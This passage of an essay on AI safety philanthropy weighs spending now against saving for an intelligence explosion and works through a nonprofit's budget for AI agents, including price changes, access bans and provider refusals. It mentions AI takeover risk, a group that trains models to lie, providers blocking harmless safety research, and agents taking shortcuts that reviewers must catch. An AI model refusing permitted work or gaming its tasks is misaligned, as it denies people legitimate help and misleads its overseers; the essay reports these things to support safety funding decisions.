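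Shareholders also can't donate shares they aren't yet free to sell. The commentator expected Anthropic to go public around December 2026 and its shareholders to be able to sell by June 2027. In a June 2026 entry in *Noah Birnbaum's Quick takes*, a thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, Birnbaum wrote that many people in the San Francisco Bay Area were already making funding decisions on the assumption that a wave of donations would arrive around the end of the year. He asked for someone to write the best case against it. Such expectations have hurt the field before. In 2022 the FTX Future Fund drew people into new safety organizations, and its money vanished within months when the cryptocurrency exchange behind it collapsed.

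Even if the money comes, someone has to decide where it goes. By one estimate, doubling the field's spending would roughly halve the value of the last dollar spent, because the best people and projects already have funding. *About me and Manifund*, by the head of the funding site Manifund, argues that grants aren't serious financial infrastructure for giving away billions. The post *we need unhobbled donors* argues that too little money reaches early projects through rapid grants.

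Scaling grants would save grantmakers' time. The Alignment Project's awards averaged £450,000, so a funder would need to make roughly 180 of them to give away $108 million. If each took 20 hours to assess, the total would be 3,600 hours. A funder could spend 1,000 hours investigating a single scaling grant of that size and still save 2,600 hours.

But a scaling grant depends on evidence from earlier payments, and Stein-Perlman warns that funders usually don't learn how well their grants performed. He says evaluating a finished grant is often no easier than evaluating an application, and he thinks paying for useless work or for grifters is worse than burning the money. Hobbhahn's design at least requires the grantee and funder to agree on a measurement before the funder pays.

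Prizes are another way around the shortage. The funder offers a fixed sum for a specified result, and anyone may compete. The Ansari XPRIZE offered $10 million for a private crewed spacecraft, and the competing teams together spent about $100 million. But competitors pay for their own failed attempts, so prizes would help small safety groups only if someone else advanced them the money for tokens.

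### Better now, but only for the first few billion

If good projects can't absorb all this money today, donors could set money aside in a compute reserve, to buy AI labor and experiment compute when AI is more capable. Most arguments for a reserve concern an intelligence explosion, a hypothesized period in which AI systems do most AI research and therefore improve their successors rapidly.

The commentator behind the $1.6 billion figure estimates what the last $1 million would achieve under each plan. His unit is a one-in-a-million reduction in the probability that AI takes over, or something equally valuable.

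| Use of the money | Value of the last $1 million | Money it could absorb, in today's terms |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety nonprofits before superintelligence | 1.5 | About $7 billion |
| Compute during an intelligence explosion | 0.4, or perhaps 1 with better investing | Tens of billions of dollars |

By these figures, another $1 billion for nonprofits now would lower the chance of a takeover by about 0.15 percentage points, while the same sum saved for compute would lower it by 0.04 to 0.1 points. A donor should therefore fund more nonprofits first. He would still put most of the field's money into compute eventually, because he thinks the nonprofits can use only a small part of the money. He calls the compute estimate very unstable and isn't certain that a donor will be able to turn money into compute or use the compute well.

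The $7 billion figure also depends heavily on the assumed investment return. He assumes that nonprofits need $1.5 billion a year now, growing 1.6 times a year, while invested money doubles every year. In today's money, each year's costs are then 1.6/2, or 0.8, times the previous year's, and the total over all future years is about $6.7 billion. If investments grew 30 percent a year instead, costs would grow faster than the investments, and the first five years alone would take about $13 billion in today's money. So the claim that donors can easily afford to fund both nonprofits and a huge reserve depends on very high investment returns.

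Stein-Perlman also estimates that a year of the whole AI safety nonprofit field is worth about 50 billion times as much as one extra dollar. By that estimate, a researcher who accounts for one five-thousandth of the field's value would be worth $10 million a year. Even if the example nonprofit's researchers were worth a tenth of that, or $1 million, losing one to free up $220,000 in pay for tokens would be a very bad trade. The estimate applies to people already doing valuable work, and he says that new entrants tend to add much less, so it supports keeping good staff more than hiring whoever is available.

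### The case for waiting

William MacAskill and Tom Davidson, of the research organization Forethought, make the case for saving in the podcast episode *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?* They argue that donors who expect transformative AI should also expect AI investments to grow, plausibly by 10 to 100 times, because markets haven't priced in its effects.

Their second argument is that organizations grow slowly today because hiring is hard, and an AI that could fully replace a researcher would remove that limit. A donor could then pay for thousands of AIs to do research in fields such as biodefense, information security or interpretability. Donors who adapted faster than large institutions might also find bargains for a while. MacAskill and Davidson think that most philanthropic money should be spent during the intelligence explosion, and they reject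 the idea that the arrival of human-level AI is a deadline for spending.

They are less sure of this than the conclusion suggests. New donors may crowd out money that others have saved, and a richer world may offer fewer good opportunities. Donors' values may also change over a long wait. They suggest a donor could guard against this by irrevocably giving the money to an independent foundation with a fixed constitution. They consider the case much weaker for small donors.

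In *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, Carol N (2026) reports that a draft by MacAskill suggested a large donor might give away 5 percent of their philanthropic budget before the end of 2029. She thinks 30 to 50 percent would be better.

Her main argument is that other donors' money will grow too. A donor who could give $1 billion this year might supply half of all philanthropic funding. If the donor waits and the $1 billion becomes $10 billion, the $100 billion a year that she expects from holders of AI shares will also have grown tenfold, to $1 trillion, and the donor's share will have fallen to 1 percent. This matters if a gift's effect depends on its share of the total, but it matters less if the other donors spend badly or if the work available to fund grows as fast as the money.

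She also thinks MacAskill's plan means waiting until people have already lost influence. To her, handing hundreds of billions of dollars to AI systems to solve alignment looks much like letting AI take over. She would scale up the use of AI while people can still direct it.

A commenter on her essay quotes a harsher view from the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who argues that saved money will do little because by then either the situation will be lost or things will be going well with plenty of funding. Carol N replies that the disagreement comes from MacAskill's values. MacAskill thinks futures in which humanity survives vary so much in quality that aiming for the best ones matters more than preventing extinction. A donor who shares that view has more reason to keep money for later, when it may be clearer how to influence which future comes about.

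### What AI investments did in 2026

The hedge fund Situational Awareness made very high returns in 2026 and then lost most of them. It was one of two funds the commentator had in mind when he said that AI-focused hedge funds had been growing about fivefold a year. Financial Express' *439% returns made him an AI investing star* reports that the fund gained 439 percent in the first half of 2026 and lost 67 percent in July. A donor who put in $1 million in January would have had $5.39 million at the end of June and $1.78 million a month later. Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness loses 65% in Q3 after leveraged AI bets unravel* gives a loss of 65 percent after fees for the third quarter. At that rate, someone who invested $1 million at the start of July would have had $350,000 left at the end of September.

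The fund had borrowed roughly four times its capital. When AI shares fell, its banks demanded cash and it had to sell nearly all its public shares. The Decoder's *Aschenbrenner's AI thesis could be correct, his timing and leverage were not* reports that some of the shares recovered just afterward. The fund's founder may have been right that AI would need far more chips and data centers, but he still lost most of the money in those shares. Separately, a Manifund reader made the broader point that anyone who could reliably earn such returns should start a competitor to the trading firm Jane Street.

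A donor who waits doesn't need to borrow, and an unleveraged fund would have lost much less. But if a charity's donors have wealth tied to AI and it keeps its reserve in AI shares too, it could lose its donors and its savings in the same month. Stein-Perlman wants Anthropic shareholders who plan to donate to sell most of their shares as soon as they can, though he would reinvest aggressively elsewhere in AI.

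### What three years of waiting would buy

Higher returns are only part of the calculation. Waiting beats spending now when

G × F × s × v > 1

G is how many times the money grows, and F is how many times more AI labor each dollar buys later. The chance that the donor can still buy and use that labor is s, and v is the value of work done later relative to the same work done today. If diminishing returns mean that four times the AI labor yields only twice the results, the formula should use the square root of G × F instead of G × F.

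The table assumes a three-year wait and a 70 percent chance that the donor can use the money. Except in the last row, the price of AI labor falls by a factor of 1.7 a year, close to Zhu's estimate for tokens of constant capability. The last two columns show the lowest v at which waiting is worthwhile.

| What happens | Growth of money | AI labor per dollar | AI labor bought | Lowest v, steady returns | Lowest v, diminishing returns |
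|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money grows 10% a year | 1.3 times | 4.9 times | 6.5 times | 22% | 56% |
| Money doubles every year | 8 times | 4.9 times | 39 times | 4% | 23% |
| The investment loses two-thirds | 0.33 times | 4.9 times | 1.6 times | 87% | 112% |
| Money doubles every year, but so does the price of AI labor | 8 times | 0.125 times | 1 time | 143% | 143% |

Cheaper AI labor alone makes a strong case for delaying work that will be just as useful in three years. A group that wants to summarize 10,000 old papers, for example, could keep its money in a savings account until then. The case is weaker for testing a model that millions of people are about to use, because the result is worth little after the company has replaced the model. Someone who agrees with Mowshowitz would set v near zero for most safety work, and then waiting is not the better choice in any row. MacAskill might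 set v above 1 for some kinds of work, if an AI researcher in 2029 could influence decisions that nobody is making yet.

In the last row, demand for compute cancels the investor's gains. During an intelligence explosion, AI companies would want the same chips for their own research, and they might keep their best models to themselves. High returns on AI shares would probably coincide with scarce compute, because demand for the companies' products would be driving up the share price. A reserve of shares would therefore only partly protect a donor against expensive compute, and it wouldn't help if a company refused to sell.

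The table also leaves out the people who would use the compute. Carol N argues that organizations need calendar time to work out what to do, build trust among their staff and earn legitimacy with outsiders. Donors need practice too, and she doubts that many could go quickly from small gifts to huge ones, though she names MacKenzie Scott as the standard example of someone who did. Experienced reviewers of agents' work would also be scarce, and a donor who waits would compete for them with everyone else who had waited.

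MacAskill has a similar worry about his own argument. Giving well at large scale may depend on learning from the real world step by step, which no amount of AI labor can speed up. A thousand agents could design a better way to report AI incidents overnight, but a government would still need to use it for months to find out whether companies complied. If much of the useful work is like this, a donor who starts later with a hundred times the money will still have to wait for real-world results.

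Stein-Perlman makes a more modest case for delay. He thinks donors often miss the best opportunities because they haven't heard of them, and says that almost all his friends regret past donations and wish they had saved until they knew more. That supports waiting a few months to investigate a grant, but not holding money for an intelligence explosion, since a donor who never funds anything learns little about what works.

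MacAskill himself thinks the best spending now may be whatever lets donors give more, and more effectively, when it matters most. Hobbhahn's first payments fit that description. Twenty of them would cost $100 million, about 6 percent of one year's estimated giving, and would show which kinds of safety work can absorb a large reserve. They would also give teams experience running such pipelines on several generations of models. A donor with tens of billions of dollars could make all twenty payments and still save nearly all of the money.

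A safety organization is less free to wait than a large donor. The example nonprofit's $220,000 is meant for this year's research, and if its director kept the money for three years, her donors might reasonably ask why they had given it. She could still delay a few tasks that agents will soon do more cheaply and spend the money on work that can't wait.

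## Keeping a mixed budget working through price and access changes

Suppose the director of the example nonprofit cancels the search for a seventh researcher in January. She adds the $220,000 she had set aside to the $80,000 she already spends on AI labor, for a total of $300,000 for the year to cover her agents' tokens and the GPU time their experiments use. If her eight technical staff each spent at the October median for OpenAI's researchers, the money would run out in 16 working days, so she needs to set limits before the first run.

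### Four quarters of agent spending

She starts her plan from the time available for review. Her staff can each review for ten hours a week, or 920 hours a quarter in total. She expects automatic tests and better instructions to cut review from two hours an attempt to 1.25 by the summer. As before, each attempt costs $100 in tokens and GPU time, and one in four attempts passes.

| Quarter | Review time per attempt | Attempts staff can review | Planned spending | Monthly cap per person | Spending if everyone reaches the cap |
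|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–March | 2 hours | 460 | $46,000 | $2,000 | $48,000 |
| April–June | 1.6 hours | 575 | $57,500 | $2,500 | $60,000 |
| July–September | 1.25 hours | 736 | $73,600 | $3,200 | $76,800 |
| October–December | 1.25 hours | 736 | $73,600 | $3,200 | $76,800 |

Even if everyone reached the cap every month, $38,400 would remain for price rises, tests of backup models and emergencies. The cap goes up only if review gets faster. If an attempt still takes two hours to review in June, the cap stays at $2,000 and the unspent money can go toward a hire.

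Projects need a cap too. Five people who each stayed within $2,000 a month could still put $30,000, almost two-thirds of the first quarter's money, into one weak idea. The director could require her approval once a project passes 30 percent of the quarter's budget.

Each attempt gets one line in a log that records who started it, the project, the model, the cost, the staff minutes spent on it, and whether the reviewer accepted it. A reviewer who rejects an attempt adds a sentence explaining why. Software can fill in everything except the staff minutes and the reviewer's verdict.

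The director plans to reconsider the choice on September 1. A search takes about four months, so if she decided to hire then, a researcher would start in January, when the next budget begins. If she waited until the end of December, the researcher would start in May and do little useful work before August. She also writes down what would change her mind, such as a cost per accepted result above the $2,460 a researcher would need, or review that regularly takes more than ten hours a week. If two reviewers leave, or the main model is unavailable for over a month, she reconsiders immediately.

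### Overspending

In April 2026, Uber's chief technology officer, Praveen Neppalli Naga, said that the AI budget he had expected to need was "blown away already" (Bratton, 2026, *Uber CTO Shows How Claude Code Can Blow Up AI Budgets*). Rogelberg (2026) reported in *After blowing through its entire 2026 AI budget in months* that the company had encouraged employees to use AI tools as much as possible and had ranked engineers by usage on leaderboards.

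An Uber spokesperson later confirmed that the company caps each employee's spending at $1,500 a month per coding tool (Lung, 2026, *Uber caps staff use of AI coding tools after blowing its budget*). Employees can see their spending on a dashboard and ask permission to exceed the cap. Because an employee with two tools could spend $3,000 a month under this rule, the director's cap covers all tools together.

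Other changes probably helped more than the cap. Weekly agent requests at Uber grew 9.4 times between February and August while total AI spending stayed level from April, according to *Uber cuts AI costs even as usage jumps* (Mills, 2026). Uber sent small tasks to cheaper models, limited interactive sessions to 400,000 tokens and showed engineers the running cost. It also kept cached text for an hour instead of five minutes, because engineers often left sessions idle. A ten-person group can copy most of this by changing settings. The figures are Uber's own, though, and in May its chief operating officer still couldn't connect the extra usage to more useful features for customers.

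To catch overspending early, every Monday the director compares the share of the quarter's money spent with the share of the quarter that has passed. She should also set a hard limit in the provider's account, because a dashboard shows overspending but doesn't stop it. An agent user spending $7,000 a day, like OpenAI's heaviest tenth, would reach a $2,000 monthly cap in less than three working hours.

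Reaching a cap isn't enough reason to raise it. Data from the software company Jellyfish suggest that the heaviest users are twice as productive as others but use ten times the resources, according to InternetUA's *Мільйони доларів за токени* (2026), which relays a TechCrunch report. If so, the second unit of output takes nine times the resources of the first. A researcher who wants a higher cap should show accepted results, not usage.

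### Unread output

Agents can stay within budget and still produce more work than anyone reviews. If staff started the planned 460 attempts in the first quarter but left 115 of them unreviewed, each accepted result would cost about $1,490 instead of $1,360.

Staff should watch the age of the oldest unread attempt. Once more than a week's worth of attempts is waiting, about 40 at first, nobody should start a new run until the queue shrinks. The director should count an attempt as rejected if it is still unread after a month, because the group's code and questions will have changed by then. That way, the acceptance rate in the log will reflect what staff could use.

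### Price rises, rate limits and expiring credits

Token prices have fallen on average, but a provider can change the terms of a plan within days. On June 30, 2026, Anthropic announced that subscribers could use its Claude Fable 5 model for up to half of their weekly limits through July 7 and would then need to buy credits (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). After complaints, it extended the deadline to July 12 (Android Authority, *Fable 5's second act on Claude ends today*, 2026). GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, switched from flat fees to charging by token use (Outlook Business, *Uber Caps AI Tool Usage After Exhausting Yearly Budget*, 2026).

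Groups on flat subscriptions are the most exposed to price and access changes. At API prices, Gusev and Bernal Neira's usage would have cost nearly 19 times what they paid. A director with subscriptions should work out the same ratio from her own usage log before a provider changes its terms.

A price rise can make planned work unaffordable long before agents stop being worthwhile. If token prices doubled in July, an attempt would cost $140 instead of $100, and the planned 736 attempts would cost another $29,440, most of the reserve. But an accepted result would cost $1,160 instead of $1,000, still less than half the cost of having a researcher produce it. The director could cut the number of attempts, move easier tasks to a cheaper model or ask a funder for more money. Prepaying for a year would protect her from the rise but leave less cash for a hire.

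Rate limits restrict how much a customer can use in a given period, and they usually show up in the log as rejected requests. They matter most before a deadline, so staff should run long jobs overnight and ask for a higher limit a month ahead.

Expiring credits create the opposite problem, because an organization may not be able to use them in time. Suppose a company donates $60,000 of credits that lapse at the end of June, but the nonprofit's 1,035 planned attempts by then would use only $41,400 of tokens. Using the rest would require 465 more attempts, which would cost $27,900 in GPU time and take over 700 hours of review. The director should spend credits before cash and ask for an extension as soon as the log shows that some will go unused. If the company refuses, letting the credits lapse is usually cheaper than running extra attempts to use them up.

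### Losing access to a model

On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for selected partners, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic couldn't check nationality in real time, so it cut off every customer from both models. Its other models stayed available. Fable 5 came back on July 1, but by then only some US organizations had regained access to Mythos 5.

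If the nonprofit had relied on Fable 5, its staff would have lost 12 weekdays, or about 120 attempts at the planned rate. They could have switched to an older Claude model on the Monday. If that model couldn't handle the hard tasks, the staff could have used the roughly 190 hours no longer needed for review to build nine tests by hand. Another $24,000 from the reserve would have paid a contractor to build ten more. The group would still have fallen well short of its plan, so it should keep a list of tasks ranked by which ones people would do first.

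A future order might exclude only some of a group's staff, since a company that could verify nationality would have no reason to cut off everyone. So at least two people with different immigration statuses should be able to run each project's agents.

Other 2026 restrictions depended on where an organization was. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on September 1 without first giving it to the UK AI Security Institute for testing, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Later that month, reports said the White House had asked both Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold new models from the institute (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI*). The administration reversed that request in October, according to a Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s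 testing of AI models* (2026).

Since November 12, Anthropic has also barred organizations registered in, headquartered in or mostly controlled from an unsupported country, wherever their staff work. The rule extends to access through cloud companies and resellers, according to CNews' *Мы запрещаем вам все* (2026). An executive at a Russian AI company estimated that nine in ten active Russian accounts had faced some restriction, and that fewer than 5 percent of the users asked to prove their identity had succeeded, according to Vedomosti's *Около 90% российских пользователей Claude могли столкнуться с ограничениями* (2026). A group with a foreign parent organization should read the provider's rules before it cancels a hire.

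### Refusals that block safety work

Safety research often looks like the misuse that providers try to stop. The example nonprofit trains models to lie, and other groups study cyberattacks or dangerous biology. In September, Anthropic disclosed that it had banned working scientists whose use of Claude could have supported biological weapons development, though it said it couldn't assert they meant harm (CBS News, *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*).

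Providers also block harmless requests as a safety margin. When Anthropic restored Fable 5, it added a filter that flags ordinary coding and debugging requests more often than before. The user gets a notice, and the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead.

Silent restrictions are harder to plan for. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it reduced the model's usefulness for developing frontier language models without telling users. Within days it apologized and promised to make the limits visible (Willison 2026, *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*). Anthropic estimated that the limits affected about 0.03 percent of traffic, mainly work on large training runs and chip design (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Restricts Claude Fable 5 on Frontier AI Development Tasks*). A nonprofit that fine-tunes small models would probably not have noticed, but an evaluator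 measuring how well Fable 5 could do AI research might have published a score that was too low.

Jiahao Shao, a doctoral student in Hong Kong, claimed in the autumn that Claude had ended his sessions or moved him to an older model when he automated fine-tuning work, according to *Anthropic начала массово блокировать платящих пользователей при попытках обучения* (2026). Anthropic hadn't commented when the article appeared, so the cause is unknown.

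The nonprofit can spot such problems in the log if it records which model answered. Another sign is a fall in acceptance for one kind of task while the others hold steady. The nonprofit could also rerun the same five software-graded tasks every week, which would cost $4,600 over 46 working weeks at $20 per task.

The best remedy is to ask the provider for approved access before the work starts. In October, Anthropic announced that it would let vetted organizations test the cyber capabilities of its strongest models, according to Sina's *Anthropic扩大先进AI模型访问权限，允许特定机构开展网络安全测试* (2026). If approval doesn't come, staff can use an open-weight model or do the task themselves. They shouldn't reword requests to get past a block, because the provider could close the whole organization's account.

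### What each fallback costs

The table uses the first quarter's costs, with $60 of experiment compute and two hours of review per attempt. The token prices and acceptance rates are invented, and a director would replace them with her own figures.

| Option | Tokens or GPU rental per attempt | Share accepted | Cost per accepted result | What it protects against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main model | $40 | 25% | $1,360 | – |
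| Older model, same provider | $40 | 20% | $1,700 | Loss of the newest model |
| Second provider | $50 | 22% | $1,590 | One company's prices, refusals or bans |
| Open-weight model through a hosting company | $10 | 15% | $2,070 | Restrictions at several closed providers |
| Same open-weight model, eight rented GPUs, 40 hours a week | $20 | 15% | $2,130 | The hosting company dropping the model |
| Same GPUs, running all week | $84 | 15% | $2,560 | The same |
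| A researcher | – | – | $2,460 | Loss of every agent |

The open-weight model has the cheapest tokens but costs more per result than either closed alternative, because more of its attempts fail and each failure takes two hours to review. Run through a hosting company, it costs less per result than the researcher only if reviewers accept more than about 13 percent of its attempts. Renting GPUs makes sense if the group can keep them busy or has confidential data it can't send to a provider. Anthropic, for example, has required customers of Fable 5 to let it keep their data for 30 days. The largest open-weight models may need more than eight GPUs.

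In late 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. That estimate is too old to settle a choice between them in 2027, and the gap varies by task. When Anthropic checked the software flaws that had led to the June order, it found that Kimi K2.7, an open-weight Chinese model, could identify the same ones as Fable 5. The gap may be much larger on tasks that need several days of reasoning.

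A second provider is the best first backup for most groups, but the White House's September request affected two American companies at once. Downloaded weights are the only option here that neither a company nor a government can easily switch off. The director could therefore test one closed and one open backup each quarter, with ten past tasks for each. This would cost about $2,000 and take about 40 hours of review. Ten tasks are too few to measure a small difference in quality, but they would show whether the group's instructions and software work with each backup model at all.

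### Donated tokens and independence

Evaluation organizations face a further risk when the company whose model they test also supplies their tokens, as METR's donors do. The arrangement saves charitable money, but the company could make an evaluator's work much harder by ending the gift. Even without a threat, an evaluator might choose a less awkward test or soften a conclusion, and readers can't see the tests it decided not to run. This is an argument about incentives, and none of the episodes above shows an evaluator softening a finding.

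Paying full price would remove only part of the dependency. It would send donors' money to the company under test and wouldn't buy access to an unreleased model. The UK AI Security Institute has government funding, but it tests models before release under voluntary agreements and didn't get Mythos 5.1. In October, Britain's AI minister confirmed that the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but said that a country relying on others' technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

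As safeguards, METR says it accepts no payment for its risk assessments and labels its partnership reports. Readers can then judge each report with the relationship in mind, but they can't learn from a label what the company would have done after a harsher report.

A budget holder can reduce the dependency further:

- Use a company's donated tokens only to run that company's models, and buy AI labor with cash, preferably from a different provider. Otherwise a company's own model may end up grading its sibling.
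- Keep enough cash to finish any evaluation already under way, or at least a reduced version of it. At $100 a run, 200 runs might answer the main question for $20,000.
- Agree in writing that the evaluator decides what to publish, that the company may only correct facts and remove confidential details, and that it must give 60 days' notice before ending the gift.

An AI company can refuse to share its next model with an evaluator, whatever the evaluator's budget. Evaluators should therefore keep some work that uses open-weight models, so that they can finish it without anyone's permission.

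### What disappears with a junior post

When a small group cancels a hire, it is often the most junior one, because agents seem best at the coding and routine experiments that new researchers usually do. Uber, too, said in May that it would hire more slowly than planned because of the benefits of using AI internally, as Lung reported. But people learn to judge experiments partly by running them badly and finding out why. A group that stops hiring beginners has to recruit its future reviewers from other organizations, which may also have stopped hiring beginners.

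The shortage reduces output more when a group uses agents heavily. At 1.25 hours an attempt, each of the nonprofit's eight technical staff can review about 370 attempts a year. If one leaves and nobody is ready to take over, the nonprofit loses about 90 accepted results a year as well as that person's own research.

Replacing a person with agents also loses what that person remembered. A senior researcher may know that the group dropped a test two years ago because the model had seen the answers in training. An agent that has only the code could build the same test again. Reviewers' notes in the log preserve some of this knowledge if staff write them honestly and agents receive them with new tasks. The director can also ask staff to build one test in ten by hand, so they can still spot when an agent has taken a shortcut.

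Junior staff need supervision from the same people who review agents' work, and many leave soon after they become useful. A ten-person group may reasonably leave most training to universities and fellowships. But on September 1, the director should consider other options besides hiring a senior researcher or paying for another year of agents.

Suppose a research assistant's loaded cost is $130,000. The same money would buy 1,300 agent attempts and perhaps 325 accepted results, so the assistant looks like a poor trade on first-year output alone. But at the planned pace the group would accept more than 700 results a year, and few research questions need that many deception tests. If the last 325 would add little, the group can hire the assistant and keep $170,000 for agents. The assistant could spend the first year building tests by hand and checking agents' work alongside a senior reviewer,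 then review alone in the second.
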